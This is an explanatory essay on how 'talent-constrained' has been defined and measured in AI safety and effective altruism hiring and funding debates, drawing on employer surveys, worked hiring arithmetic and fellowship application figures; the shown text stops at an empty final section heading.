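# What "talent-constrained" means in debates about funding AI safety

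## What can "talent-constrained" mean?

The field of AI safety aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing large-scale harm. Its technical researchers study how to train, test and control AI systems so that they behave as their developers intend. Others in the field work on law, standards, government policy and public campaigns. Since about 2015, career advisers, employers and donors have called the field "talent-constrained", meaning roughly that it lacked people more than it lacked money. People have used the phrase to make at least four different claims, each of which calls for a different response from someone choosing a career or deciding where to donate.

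### Employers, funders and training programmes

The AI safety field is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 worked in technical research. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. Some readers thought the total was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with McAleese's 30. Another noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and suspected that the true total was 50 to 100% higher.

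AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ some of these people. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) judged that the safety staff of such companies might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. Nonprofit employers include METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to stay in control of systems that may be working against their users. Governments also hire, for instance at the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, and about a dozen professors run university groups. Most of these employers are tiny. The 67 active technical organisations on McAleese's list average nine full-time staff each, and an employer of that size can hardly teach more than a few newcomers at once.

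The nonprofits rely largely on donations. Their biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mostly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), it was on course to give about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, half of that to global health charities. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving, put its expected AI grants for 2026 at around $1 billion in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). In November 2025, it made a single grant of $36.6 million to Redwood Research. The OpenAI Foundation and employees of the AI companies also fund the field, according to Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026).

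Grantmakers find, assess and recommend projects for funders. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which draws on about three years of writing on hiring, cites an estimate of only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the whole field. Zurek also thinks Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money.

Newcomers usually enter through a fellowship, a programme of some months in which they do supervised work while possible employers observe them. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), compared the projects offered by four such programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp). Most of the programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for outsiders to the field, don't require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people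 to finish technical fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for everyone working in the field a year earlier. McAleese's figure is probably too low, and some people attend more than one fellowship, but the training programmes are clearly large relative to the field.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, popularised the phrase "talent-constrained". Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011, and its name refers to the approximate length of a working life. It has about 50 staff and offers free advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. It grew up within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money or time can do the most good. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 80,000 Hours put great weight in its early years on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid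 job to donate much of the income. From around 2015 it favoured direct work, which means working on a problem oneself.

AI safety was then one of several causes the charity covered, along with global health, farm animals and others. 80,000 Hours (2025) narrowed its main focus to the arrival of artificial general intelligence only much later. Its job board followed in July 2026, when 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it was removing senior and mid-career roles in some other areas. So when its staff wrote in 2015 or 2018 that "the community" or "organisations" needed talent, they meant effective altruism as a whole, including AI safety groups.

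### What the definitions compare

The idea predates Todd. In *On the concept of talent constrained organizations* (2014), Vipul Naik called an organisation talent-constrained if it would turn down a substantial sum, enough to pay several people at its existing salaries, to get one superstar. He meant a single employer considering an exceptional candidate.

Todd's definition, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, dates from November 2015 and concerns a whole cause, such as AI safety or global health. A type of talent, X, constrains a cause if adding a paid worker with X would create much more progress than adding that worker's salary in money. Write P for progress, L for the number of workers with talent X, M for the money the cause has left after paying them, and w for one salary. The condition is then

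P(L + 1, M) − P(L, M) ≫ P(L, M + w) − P(L, M).

On the left side, the cause gets a worker whose pay is already covered, while on the right it gets only the money for her pay, which it can spend on anything, including trying to hire someone like her. If it could always hire such a person immediately, the right side would be worth at least as much as the left, and no talent gap could exist. The definition therefore picks out causes in which turning money into the right workers is slow or expensive. Todd accepted this, writing that money can always be exchanged for talent at some rate, but that an employer might have to pay unusually high salaries or wait a long time while people train.

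He also offered economists a version in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. In this version, a cause has a talent gap when the elasticity of output with respect to talent X is much higher than its elasticity with respect to the funding that would pay for X at market rates. For small changes, this is equivalent to the first version, which compares the progress from one more worker with the progress from one more salary. Suppose 20 researchers earn $100,000 each, a pay bill of $2 million. A twenty-first researcher adds 5% to the headcount, and if output then rises by 4%, the talent elasticity is 0.8. A further $100,000 adds 5% to the pay bill, and if output then rises by only 1%, the funding elasticity is 0.2. Both versions give a ratio of four to one.

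Todd set no threshold for "much more" and said he would welcome further work on the definition. To find out where a cause stood, he suggested asking its leaders how they would trade extra funding against possible hires. His colleagues had tried this on four professors of biomedical research, asking how much annual funding each would give up for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions. These answers don't show how much the professors would have given up for an ordinary researcher. The X in the definition marks that distinction, but the shorthand "talent-constrained" omits it.

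Three years later, in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (November 2018), 80,000 Hours tried to clear up the confusion and reported another definition that it and other organisations sometimes used. Under this definition, an organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. Unlike Todd's, this definition applies to a single employer, and it compares a worker with the donations she could make from a different career rather than with her salary.

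A footnote to the 2018 article acknowledges a flaw in this definition. Suppose two employers have enough money, and each has a vacancy that would be worth $300,000 a year to fill. The first needs a chief operating officer, and the best candidates could donate $250,000 a year from jobs in business. The second needs a community organiser, and the best candidates could donate $20,000 a year. Under the definition, the second employer has a much larger gap ($280,000 against $50,000), though both want their hire equally. (The footnote uses the same two jobs but gives no figures; the ones here are invented.) In *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (2019), Jon Behar took up the objection and proposed a definition closer to ordinary speech, under which an organisation is talent-constrained when it lacks the people it needs and cannot hire them reasonably easily despite offering competitive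 pay.

A cause can be talent-constrained when the employers in it are not, and vice versa. Todd's 2015 examples include promoting migration for humanitarian reasons. Very few organisations existed for a donor to fund, but he thought anyone able to set up a credible one would probably find the money. That cause had a talent gap but almost no vacancies. Conversely, an employer can struggle to hire because nobody wants to work there, even if the cause has enough talent. The EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* describes two imaginary organisations of ten staff. Organisation A has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable, so it is talent-constrained. Organisation B has been approached by several suitable people but cannot afford them, so it is funding-constrained, and extra money would let it make much more progress. Real employers may be neither.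 In a 2018 article, 80,000 Hours noted that several respondents to a survey that year reported being short of neither money nor skills. An organisation can also be held back by limited management capacity or an unsettled plan.

These definitions all measure what a suitable person would add once hired. They don't measure a job-seeker's chances of being hired, which depend on how many others apply and whether she is suitable. 80,000 Hours pointed out that a typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3 to 30%. The fewer people have a skill, the more one of them adds, but the less likely any given applicant is to have it. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (July 2025) describes one person's applications since January for about 25 roles across effective altruism, each with hundreds of candidates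 and one with more than 1,200, and concludes that the movement already had plenty of capable people to choose from. These numbers come from a single applicant, and many of the same people presumably applied for several of the roles. Even if the numbers are taken at face value, Todd's definition could still hold for every one of those roles.

### Four claims under one phrase

*An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, by the pseudonymous blogger agent18, includes a reviewer's reply to a draft on the subject. The reviewer could not tell what would count as evidence, and asked whether a shortage of researchers meant that nobody would switch fields for double the salary or that nobody could learn the new field in a few years. The reviewer advised splitting the claim until each piece was narrow enough to test against examples.

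Todd's 2015 article already gave four separate explanations for unspent money. On AI safety, he wrote that two university institutes had raised large grants and might not fill all their posts, that Elon Musk had given $10 million and Open Philanthropy another $1 million, and that further funders, including billionaires, saw too few people to support. He said this was because the skills take many years to gain and few people were interested. Elsewhere in the article, he wrote that some causes particularly need leaders, and that it takes time to check newcomers' skills and come to trust them enough to fund them.

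**Applicant shortage** means that too few people want or seek the work. If this is the problem, vacancies attract few applications of any quality, fellowships have empty places, and publicity leads fairly directly to more hires. The remedy is outreach through university groups, advertising, talks and general career advice. Muehlhauser appeared to report such a shortage in May 2026, when he announced that Coefficient Giving had extended the deadline for its grantmaker posts because of "insufficient applications". But the phrase could mean too few applications or too few good ones, and the second would be a different problem.

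If instead there is a **skills mismatch**, many people apply but few have the skills that the open roles require. One would expect crowded hiring rounds that end without a hire, and employers who describe the person they need in narrow terms. The 2018 list of needs in AI was narrow, and included machine-learning researchers able to do field-defining work and interested in safety, operations staff who could run nonprofits of under 50 people, and policy experts with the standing to take influential government jobs. In *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization*, Joey (2017), an employer outside AI safety, similarly complained that the people organisations sought differed from the people that training groups concentrated on. The remedy is to teach the missing skills or persuade people who have them to change fields, since publicity aimed at everybody would mainly produce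 more rejections.

A **senior shortage** means that too few people can work unsupervised, set a research direction or lead others. If this were the problem, junior posts would fill quickly and good candidates would be turned away, while senior posts would stay vacant for months. Employers would choose even junior staff by how little supervision they seemed to need. Behar described such a split in effective altruism in 2019, when management and government expertise were scarce but well-qualified young candidates struggled to get hired. Zurek reports much the same for AI safety research in 2026. The remedies would be to recruit mid-career people, keep and promote existing staff, and add research managers, who guide other people's projects and need not be outstanding researchers themselves. Another large intake of beginners would leave more people waiting for supervision, at least for the years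 it takes some of them to become senior.

The last claim is about **vetting and training capacity**, which is how many newcomers and proposals the field can assess, supervise and bring up to standard in a given time. In the discussion under Naik's article, the writer gwern made an early version of this claim, suggesting that the shortage was of "reliably diagnosable" talented people. Employers cannot use higher salaries to compete for people whose ability they cannot recognise. The chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, agreed in a reply that other good hires were probably available and that he did not know what they looked like. If capacity is the limit, suitable people fail to get in, similar programmes reach different decisions on nearly identical candidates, personal recommendations carry great weight, and money goes unspent.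 The remedy is more assessors, supervisors and grantmakers, or arrangements that let employers share what they have learned about a candidate. Muehlhauser makes this claim about grants, writing that with one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

A skills mismatch and a lack of vetting capacity look alike from outside, since in both cases many apply and few get in. One way to distinguish them would be to take a random sample of people rejected after a quick look and assess them at length. Almost none would prove suitable if the problem is a mismatch, but a fair number would if it is vetting. A shortage of senior people and a lack of training capacity are harder to distinguish, because the people who supervise newcomers are themselves senior. Muehlhauser told a reader that generalist grantmaker posts often suit recent graduates, but that his organisation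 can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. His one vacancy notice therefore involves at least two of the claims. Todd was also combining them by 2020. In a podcast interview quoted on the EA Forum, he named the main bottlenecks as specialist skills and the "organizational capacity, infrastructure, and management to help train people up".

### A worked hiring example

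An invented field makes the differences easier to see. It has 1,000 applicants, of whom 6%, or 60, are suitable. Employers have time to assess 300 of them in depth and choose those 300 at random, so on average they find 18 suitable people. Five supervisors can each take four newcomers, which gives 20 places. Donors have put up money for 40 posts. The number of hires cannot exceed any of these three quantities:

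hires = smallest of (suitable people found, supervised places, funded posts) = smallest of (18, 20, 40) = 18.

| Change to the field | Suitable people found | Supervised places | Funded posts | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 40 | 18 |
| 2,000 applicants of the same quality | 18 | 20 | 40 | 18 |
| Twice the money | 18 | 20 | 80 | 18 |
| Ten supervisors | 18 | 40 | 40 | 18 |
| 600 assessments | 36 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
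| 600 assessments and ten supervisors | 36 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

Doubling the number of applicants doesn't change the number of hires, because employers still look closely at only 300 applicants. It only lowers the average applicant's chance of being hired from 1.8% to 0.9%. Doubling the money adds 40 more posts, which stay empty. Doubling the assessment finds 36 suitable people, but the supervisors can take only 20, so employers turn away 16 people they know to be good. Assessment limits hiring up to the twentieth hire and supervision limits it after that, so a recruiter who saw only two extra hires might wrongly conclude that assessment had never been the problem.

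By Todd's definition, the original field has a talent gap. One more suitable person whose ability was already certain would raise hires to 19, while funding one more salary would change nothing. Yet the field fails to hire 42 suitable applicants, and a suitable person who applies in the ordinary way gets in only three times out of ten. The field therefore needs talented people even though it rejects most of those who apply.

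Different numbers would make the other claims true. With 200 applicants, employers could assess everyone and would find 12 suitable people. More applicants would immediately lead to more hires, so the field would have an applicant shortage. If employers could assess all 1,000 applicants but only 1% were suitable, they would hire ten. More money, supervisors or assessment would not add an eleventh, so the field would have a skills mismatch. With two supervisors instead of five, employers could hire only eight people, however many good beginners were available, and the field would have a senior shortage.

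The arithmetic is simplified. Real employers read applications to decide whom to assess, rather than choosing at random, and if they judge the applications at all well, the 300 will contain more than 18 suitable people. Even the best selection methods, Zurek notes, correlate only moderately with later performance, so employers hire some people who turn out badly and reject others who would have done well. The example also has a single pool and a single kind of post, though suitability comes in degrees and differs from job to job. The figure of 18 is an average. Random samples of 300 would contain between 15 and 21 suitable people about two-thirds of the time, and in a year with unusually many, supervision would already be the tighter limit.

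Two further omissions matter more for donors. The example treats money as separate from the other limits, but a funder can pay for recruiters, managers or higher salaries, which shift those limits, if slowly. It also treats assessors and supervisors as different people. In organisations of nine staff they are often the same people, and a senior researcher supervises nobody during the weeks she spends reading applications. Doubling assessment could therefore reduce the 20 places while raising the number of suitable people found. Over several years it may instead increase the number of places, because some of this year's 18 hires will become supervisors themselves.

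## What did surveys of employers measure?

Todd had suggested finding out whether a cause lacked people or money by asking its leaders how they would trade one for the other. 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations such questions in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and other groups have since repeated parts of the surveys. At the time of the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours wrote that people had widely discussed its earlier figures and largely accepted them.

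### Who answered

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey that 38 people filled in, most of them at a leaders' meeting in Oakland, California, that August. Only four worked at AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or DeepMind. Another five came from Open Philanthropy and three from the Future of Humanity Institute, which both covered AI among other subjects. Many of the rest ran charity evaluators, animal groups or projects to build the effective altruism movement.

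80,000 Hours reported the next year's survey in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). It had 37 respondents, five of them from AI Impacts, DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The published averages combine all the respondents, so they describe effective altruist employers of the late 2010s as a group. They describe AI safety employers only to the extent that those employers resembled the rest.

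A later survey, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), covered AI safety specifically. 38 people running organisations in the field told Todd and a colleague whom they planned to hire and which qualities were hardest to find.

### Scores for talent and funding

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 16 organisations to place themselves on a scale from 1 (mainly "talent constrained") to 5 (mainly "funding constrained"). The average was 2.1. An employer short of both people and money would have to answer 3, as would an employer short of neither. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) also reports the odd result that managers who said people were the main problem spent an average of 9% of their time on hiring and 12% on fundraising. They may have thought the right candidates did not exist, or they may have been neglecting recruitment.

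From 2017, respondents gave separate scores from 0 to 4 for talent and funding. The averages were 2.5 and 1.2 in 2017, and 2.8 and 1.5 in 2018. The 2018 report restates the 2017 averages as 2.6 and 1.1, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. Neither report defines what a talent score of 3 would mean. A manager with no applications could have given that score, and so could one with 200 good applications but nobody free to supervise a newcomer.

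The 2019 survey defined talent constraint, now scored from 1 to 5. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences, sent the survey to 56 people, and *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler 2019) summarises the 33 replies. A score of 1 for talent meant that the organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them. A 5 meant that it could get none of the people it needed to grow, or was losing the good ones it had. By this definition, the manager with 200 good applications and no supervisors should answer 1.

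The scores, adjusted for the change of scale, were much the same as in 2018. If respondents read the definition carefully, that is fair evidence that suitable candidates were scarce. But when the survey asked what else held them back, they most often named management capacity and the work of onboarding new staff. One wrote that the organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer better supervision. Another said that training people for new kinds of work was a much bigger problem than the availability of good candidates. Respondents with these concerns may have let them influence their talent scores.

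80,000 Hours had tried to check the 2017 scores with a different question. It asked how much more good each organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its "quality-adjusted pool of applicants" doubled. With more weight given to larger budgets, the 18 answers averaged 28% for funding and 49% for applicants. The unweighted averages, 36% and 48%, are closer together, so the organisations that saw little use for extra money were mainly the larger ones.

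The phrase "quality-adjusted" combines the number of applicants with their skill, and 80,000 Hours admitted that people may have understood the doubling quite differently.

Suppose the invented field described earlier had ten supervisors instead of five. If "doubling the pool" means twice as many applicants of the same quality, the field still makes only 18 hires. If it means the same number of applicants, with 12% suitable instead of 6%, employers find 36 suitable people and hire them all. A manager using the first reading could therefore answer 0%, while one using the second could answer 100% about the same field. The first reading tests for an applicant shortage, and the second tests for a skills mismatch.

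The question also included no price for either doubling. Todd's definition compares one worker with one salary, while this question compares a doubled budget with a doubled pool, and nobody knows what doubling the pool would cost. Even if every respondent had understood the question the same way, a donor could not tell from the two percentages whether to pay for recruitment or for salaries.

### The price of losing a recent hire

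The most disputed figures come from a question about compensation. In 2017, respondents imagined that a typical recent hire had been unavailable, to them or anyone else, for a further three years, and named the sum, paid immediately, that would make up for it. In 2018, the wording changed slightly, so that the person had to stop working for the next three years.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
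| Junior hire, mean | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| Senior hire, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior hire, mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |

Between 23 and 27 people answered each version. The senior median tripled while the senior mean fell, as one might expect from a small group whose answers ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars to about $20 million. Some respondents had probably read the 2017 results before answering in 2018. 80,000 Hours warned when it published the 2018 figures that it had little confidence in them and did not recommend changing one's mind much because of them.

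An answer to this question is really a ratio:

compensation = good done by the hire ÷ good done by an extra dollar.

If a hire does 300 units of good in three years and an extra $1,000 does one unit, the manager should ask for $300,000. If the organisation already raises all it can use, so that an extra $1,000 does only a tenth of a unit, she should ask for $3 million for the same hire. A high figure can therefore mean that staff are very valuable or that the organisation has little use for more donations.

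A manager could avoid the second effect by imagining that she passed the money to a needier group. 80,000 Hours reviewed the figures the following May in its *Recap* (2019) and doubted that respondents had thought of this. The difference is large for an outside donor, because the donor can give to the needier group instead.

One question in the 2018 survey was directly about AI safety. Respondents estimated how much Open Philanthropy should pay to immediately add to the community a person who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the median for a person who could join an AI strategy team was $1.43 million. Most respondents did not run AI safety groups themselves. The figures are also estimates of the value of someone who already has the skills and can prove it, so they are weak evidence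 of the value of one more applicant.

Respondents also seemed to be in a hurry to hire. The survey asked how long they would wait to get two people as good as their last hire, instead of getting that one hire when they did. Half said two years or less. If two people in two years are worth one today, the value of a hire falls by a factor of √2 each year, a discount rate of 41%. But some respondents gave the second person little value because their organisation had no use for two people with the same skills, which would raise the rate for reasons unrelated to urgency.

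### Past hires and future hires

Some readers found the figures hard to reconcile with how employers were hiring. The organisations had together hired only 30 to 50 people in the past year, and they turned away candidates who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in October, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), that the figures were for people whom employers had already found, trained and come to trust. To replace one of them, employers would have to search again, spend senior staff's time on training, and risk the new person not working out.

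Write V for the value of a hire who has worked out, p for the chance that the next one will, L for the damage done by one who doesn't, and C for the cost of recruiting and training. The survey asked about V. An employer deciding whether to advertise a post needs the expected value of the next hire, which is roughly

pV − (1 − p)L − C.

If V is the 2018 junior median of $450,000, and we use the invented values p = 0.6, L = $100,000 and C = $150,000, the next hire is worth $270,000 − $40,000 − $150,000 = $80,000. If p is 0.5 instead, that falls to $25,000. A manager could therefore honestly report the $450,000 and still decide that her time was better spent on work other than recruiting.

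Commenters on the article accepted most of this, and several thought it further weakened the original survey. One pointed out that an organisation short of money can use more money, whereas these "talent constrained" organisations could not use the talent on offer. The commenter argued that comparing the two constraints was therefore misleading, and that "hiring bottleneck" would have been clearer. Gregory Lewis thought "talent constrained" did fit senior posts, though not junior ones. Others asked why the survey had not measured the value of the next hire.

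The question's author answered that managers can judge a recent hire more reliably than they can forecast a future search. Asking what they had expected of that person beforehand would not have helped either, since their answers would probably have reflected what they had learned since. Even so, the author concluded that "the framing we chose was probably a mistake", because the two values differ much more than most readers realised.

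A critic with recruiting experience argued that someone with a job offer who could earn to give instead should not use V, although the figures were supposed to help such people most. When an employer makes an offer, it has paid only for selection. It still has to train the person, build trust and risk a bad fit. Donating requires none of this, so the things that make hiring expensive also favor earning to give.

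The question's author replied that the employer has usually incurred about half the costs by then, and that donations spent on new staff incur the same hiring costs. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that if there was a limit to how fast organisations could grow, extra donations would go on salaries, advertising or grants to others rather than on more hiring.

A colleague of the author's then described an organisation that spends $1 million a year, does $10 million worth of good, and could do another $1 million worth with one more hire. That is a gain of only 10%, and its managers may see larger gains elsewhere. The critic answered that in that case the hire is not worth $1 million, because one must subtract what the managers would have achieved with the time she takes up. If they already divide their time well, the critic argued, almost nothing is left.

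The colleague put the correction at about 14%, assuming that selecting a junior hire takes a month of senior time, worth five months of junior time, out of the 36 months in the question. Unlike the critic, the colleague counted only the time spent on selection, believing that respondents had already allowed for later supervision. The critic doubted that they had. It is impossible to tell from the survey who was right, because respondents never showed how they reached their figures.

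By May 2019, 80,000 Hours was advising job-seekers, funders and employers not to rely on the exact numbers. Its *Recap* said that mistakes had probably inflated them, since most people had apparently answered after a couple of minutes' thought. Easy fundraising, the cost of replacing a hire and real differences between candidates could each have raised them further, but 80,000 Hours could not say by how much. If the cost of hiring was the main reason, it said, then checking potential hires was a key bottleneck. The high figures could therefore support either the claim that skills were scarce or the claim that vetting and training capacity was limited.

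### First and second choices

A job-seeker also needs to know what would happen if she did not apply. If the employer would hire someone almost as good, her application adds little, however valuable the post. 80,000 Hours thought the gap between the best candidate and the next could be large, and gave an example with invented figures. The best candidate would produce $150,000 of value a year and the next $110,000, and managing either would take $100,000 of a manager's time. The best candidate produces 36% more than the next, but after subtracting the cost of management, she is worth $50,000 a year and the next is worth $10,000.

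80,000 Hours also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers the employer either a new applicant or a sum of money for whichever organisations the employer names. The applicant would be better than the next best by as much as the employer's last hire had seemed to be before she started work. This wording accounts for replacement, for the difference between how good hires seem and how well they perform, and for organisations that have no use for more money. But it is complicated, and 80,000 Hours worried that people would find it harder to answer by intuition.

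In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a simpler version of the question to 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run effective altruism's core organisations. Respondents pictured a typical hiring round and said how much money would make them indifferent between their first and second choices, and then between filling the post and leaving it empty. They also said how much money the whole community would need to receive in place of a person with the same potential lifetime impact.

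| Mean answer, 2024 | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice rather than second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filled post rather than empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Such a person joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The values for a filled post are roughly a quarter (junior) and a fifth (senior) of the 2018 means, but this does not show that good staff had become easier to find. The 2018 question was about an existing employee being unable to work for anyone for three years, and Rethink Priorities warned against comparing the two directly.

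The forum attendees' medians for the first choice over the second were lower than the means, at $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. A commenter quoted these medians in the 2025 discussion under *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, whose author mistakenly dismissed them as the views of seven people. The seven respondents belonged to a separate survey of other organisations, which Rethink Priorities reported alongside the forum results, and only five of them answered the questions about hires.

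A sample of 25 is still small, and the organisers had chosen the attendees with decisions about branding and funding in mind. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some later said they felt rushed. The figures are no more specific to AI safety employers than the 2017 figures were.

A more basic objection is that employers cannot distinguish so finely between their first and second choices. Another commenter in the 2025 discussion noted that, on the mean figures, the gap between the two is about a third of the post's value, as if the first choice could do the same good in two-thirds of the hours. The commenter compared hiring with the SAT, the US university entrance test, which has many questions and has been refined for decades, yet probably could not identify the single best reader in a large group of good students. Few hiring rounds are as reliable. If an employer ran the same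 round five times and got three or four different winners, the winner of any one round would be unlikely to be much better than the runner-up.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 100 people apply, their scores and later performance are both normally distributed, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. On average, the top scorer finishes 0.36 standard deviations ahead of the second. Her expected lead in performance is half of that, 0.18, while the part of the performance difference that scores don't predict has a standard deviation of about 1.22. She therefore has about a 56% chance of performing better than the second scorer. If performance is far more unequal than a normal distribution implies, as 80,000 Hours believes it is in skilled work, a small chance of picking someone exceptional could still be worth a lot of money.

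The comparison with two-thirds of the hours is weaker because it counts the hire's whole output as the value of filling the post, ignoring the salary and supervision time that a manager saves by leaving it empty. If respondents accounted for those savings, a much smaller gap in output could produce a one-third gap in net value, as in the example of the two candidates above.

The commenter who had quoted the medians defended long hiring rounds differently, arguing that respondents were comparing two people who had both come through extensive tests. An employer that skipped the tests might hire the candidate it would have ranked tenth or lower, and could then lose much more than $50,000. The 2024 survey had no question about the tenth candidate.

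## Are too few people applying?

The surveys recorded what managers thought a hire was worth. Application counts are better evidence of whether too few people want the work. If too few did, application counts would be low and training places would go unfilled. Some programmes do have unfilled places, but nearly all published application counts are high.

### Hiring rounds from 2018 to 2022

The early counts come from effective altruism in general. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for generalist research analysts to evaluate its past grants and examine how it chose causes. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* gives no total for applications, but says that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. After three remote work tests and an interview, Open Philanthropy invited 17 people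 to a three-month paid trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one person whose work tests were so good that a trial seemed unnecessary, which means it had more than 20 applicants with very strong résumés for each hire.

Although this round drew many applicants, approaching particular people may have changed who got the jobs. Muehlhauser thought there was at least a 25% chance, for each of three of the five hires, that the person would not have applied without direct encouragement from Open Philanthropy. A few hundred more applications from strangers probably would not have changed who was hired. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard of the job from several sources in the organisation's existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach.

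The Centre for Effective Altruism later published figures for 12 jobs it had advertised between January 2021 and April 2022, which attracted about 54 applications each. Seven were full hiring rounds. One led to two hires, another to none, and the rest to one each, so about 1.9% of applications succeeded. The Centre's own figure of 2.4% left out the round that ended without a hire. The other five jobs were standing invitations to express interest, with a higher bar, and the Centre hired nobody through them.

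Readers and staff disagreed about whether these rates were unusually low. According to data from Ashby, a recruiting platform, technology companies hired about 4% of applicants for product manager jobs and made offers to about 8%. The Centre received 52 applications for a similar job and made one offer, and one reader concluded that it was several times as selective. A staff member replied that the number of applicants depended heavily on where a job was advertised. When the Centre advertised for another product manager six months later, some job boards outside effective altruism picked up the advertisement and 113 people applied. If the Centre hired one person each time, its acceptance rate roughly halved, though its standards had not changed. Experienced candidates were not plentiful either. None of the finalists in the first round had held the title of product manager, and people the staff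 member approached often declined to apply.

### Fellowships in 2026

In AI safety itself, the largest counts come from fellowships. Zurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on her own then-unpublished research. She still expected the fellowships to produce the 2,000 to 2,500 graduates mentioned earlier.

MATS, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, is somewhat less selective than that. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of its own records, reports 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for the last five cohorts. For the summer 2026 cohort, the latest of these, MATS considered about 600 people in the final stage, made about 120 offers (an acceptance rate of 5.4%) and put another 63 people on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). MATS announced that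 cohort as its largest yet.

It is hard to tell whether the newest applicants resemble the earlier ones. The share with doctorates fell from 28% to 8% in the last cohort, which would mean about 180 such applicants instead of 360. But the education categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, and the missing quarter could account for the whole drop. Before then, a bigger pool had not obviously produced better fellows. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the previous four cohorts, although mentors may judge each group by what they have come to expect.

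MATS still described reducing the risks from powerful AI as one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained challenges" in its call for applications to the winter 2027 cohort. With 18 applicants for every offer, it almost certainly didn't mean that too few people wanted to join.

Acceptance rates are a poor guide to how many people are trying to get in, because the same people apply to several programmes. If every fellowship accepted 3% of applications, there would be 75,000 applications for 2,250 places. If the average applicant sent ten, those would come from 7,500 people, and 30% of them would get a place (assuming nobody took two). The figure of ten is invented, but some people are certainly counted more than once. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* describes a 2023 fellowship, covering climate change and other risks as well as AI, that received 631 applications from 556 people because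 some applied in more than one subject.

It would also help to know how good the rejected applicants are. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), based on rejection letters from 20 organisations, sorts these applicants into near misses, people who need more training, long shots, and people who applied for the wrong kind of work, but gives no figures for the size of each group. Some programmes evidently think near misses are worth keeping in touch with. Horizon's career accelerator, for example, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays all their expenses.

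Yet Zurek also found that many technical fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Most of the 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance receive plenty of applications, but at least a few of them also leave places unfilled. She suggests that the policy programmes may have trouble finding applicants who meet the basic requirements. Another possibility is that they reject suitable people by mistake.

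Some programmes could fill their empty places if more people applied. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, mostly outside AI safety, had about 20 places in 2019 and accepted 17 people, 11.7% of applicants. It told the blogger agent18 that it would have accepted more if there had been better candidates. The next year it received more than ten times as many applications and, according to *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, thought it would probably find more suitable people than it had seed grants for. Wider recruitment could fix the 2019 shortage, but AI safety fellowships that reject 97% of applicants are much closer to the programme's position in 2020.

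### The 2025 exchange

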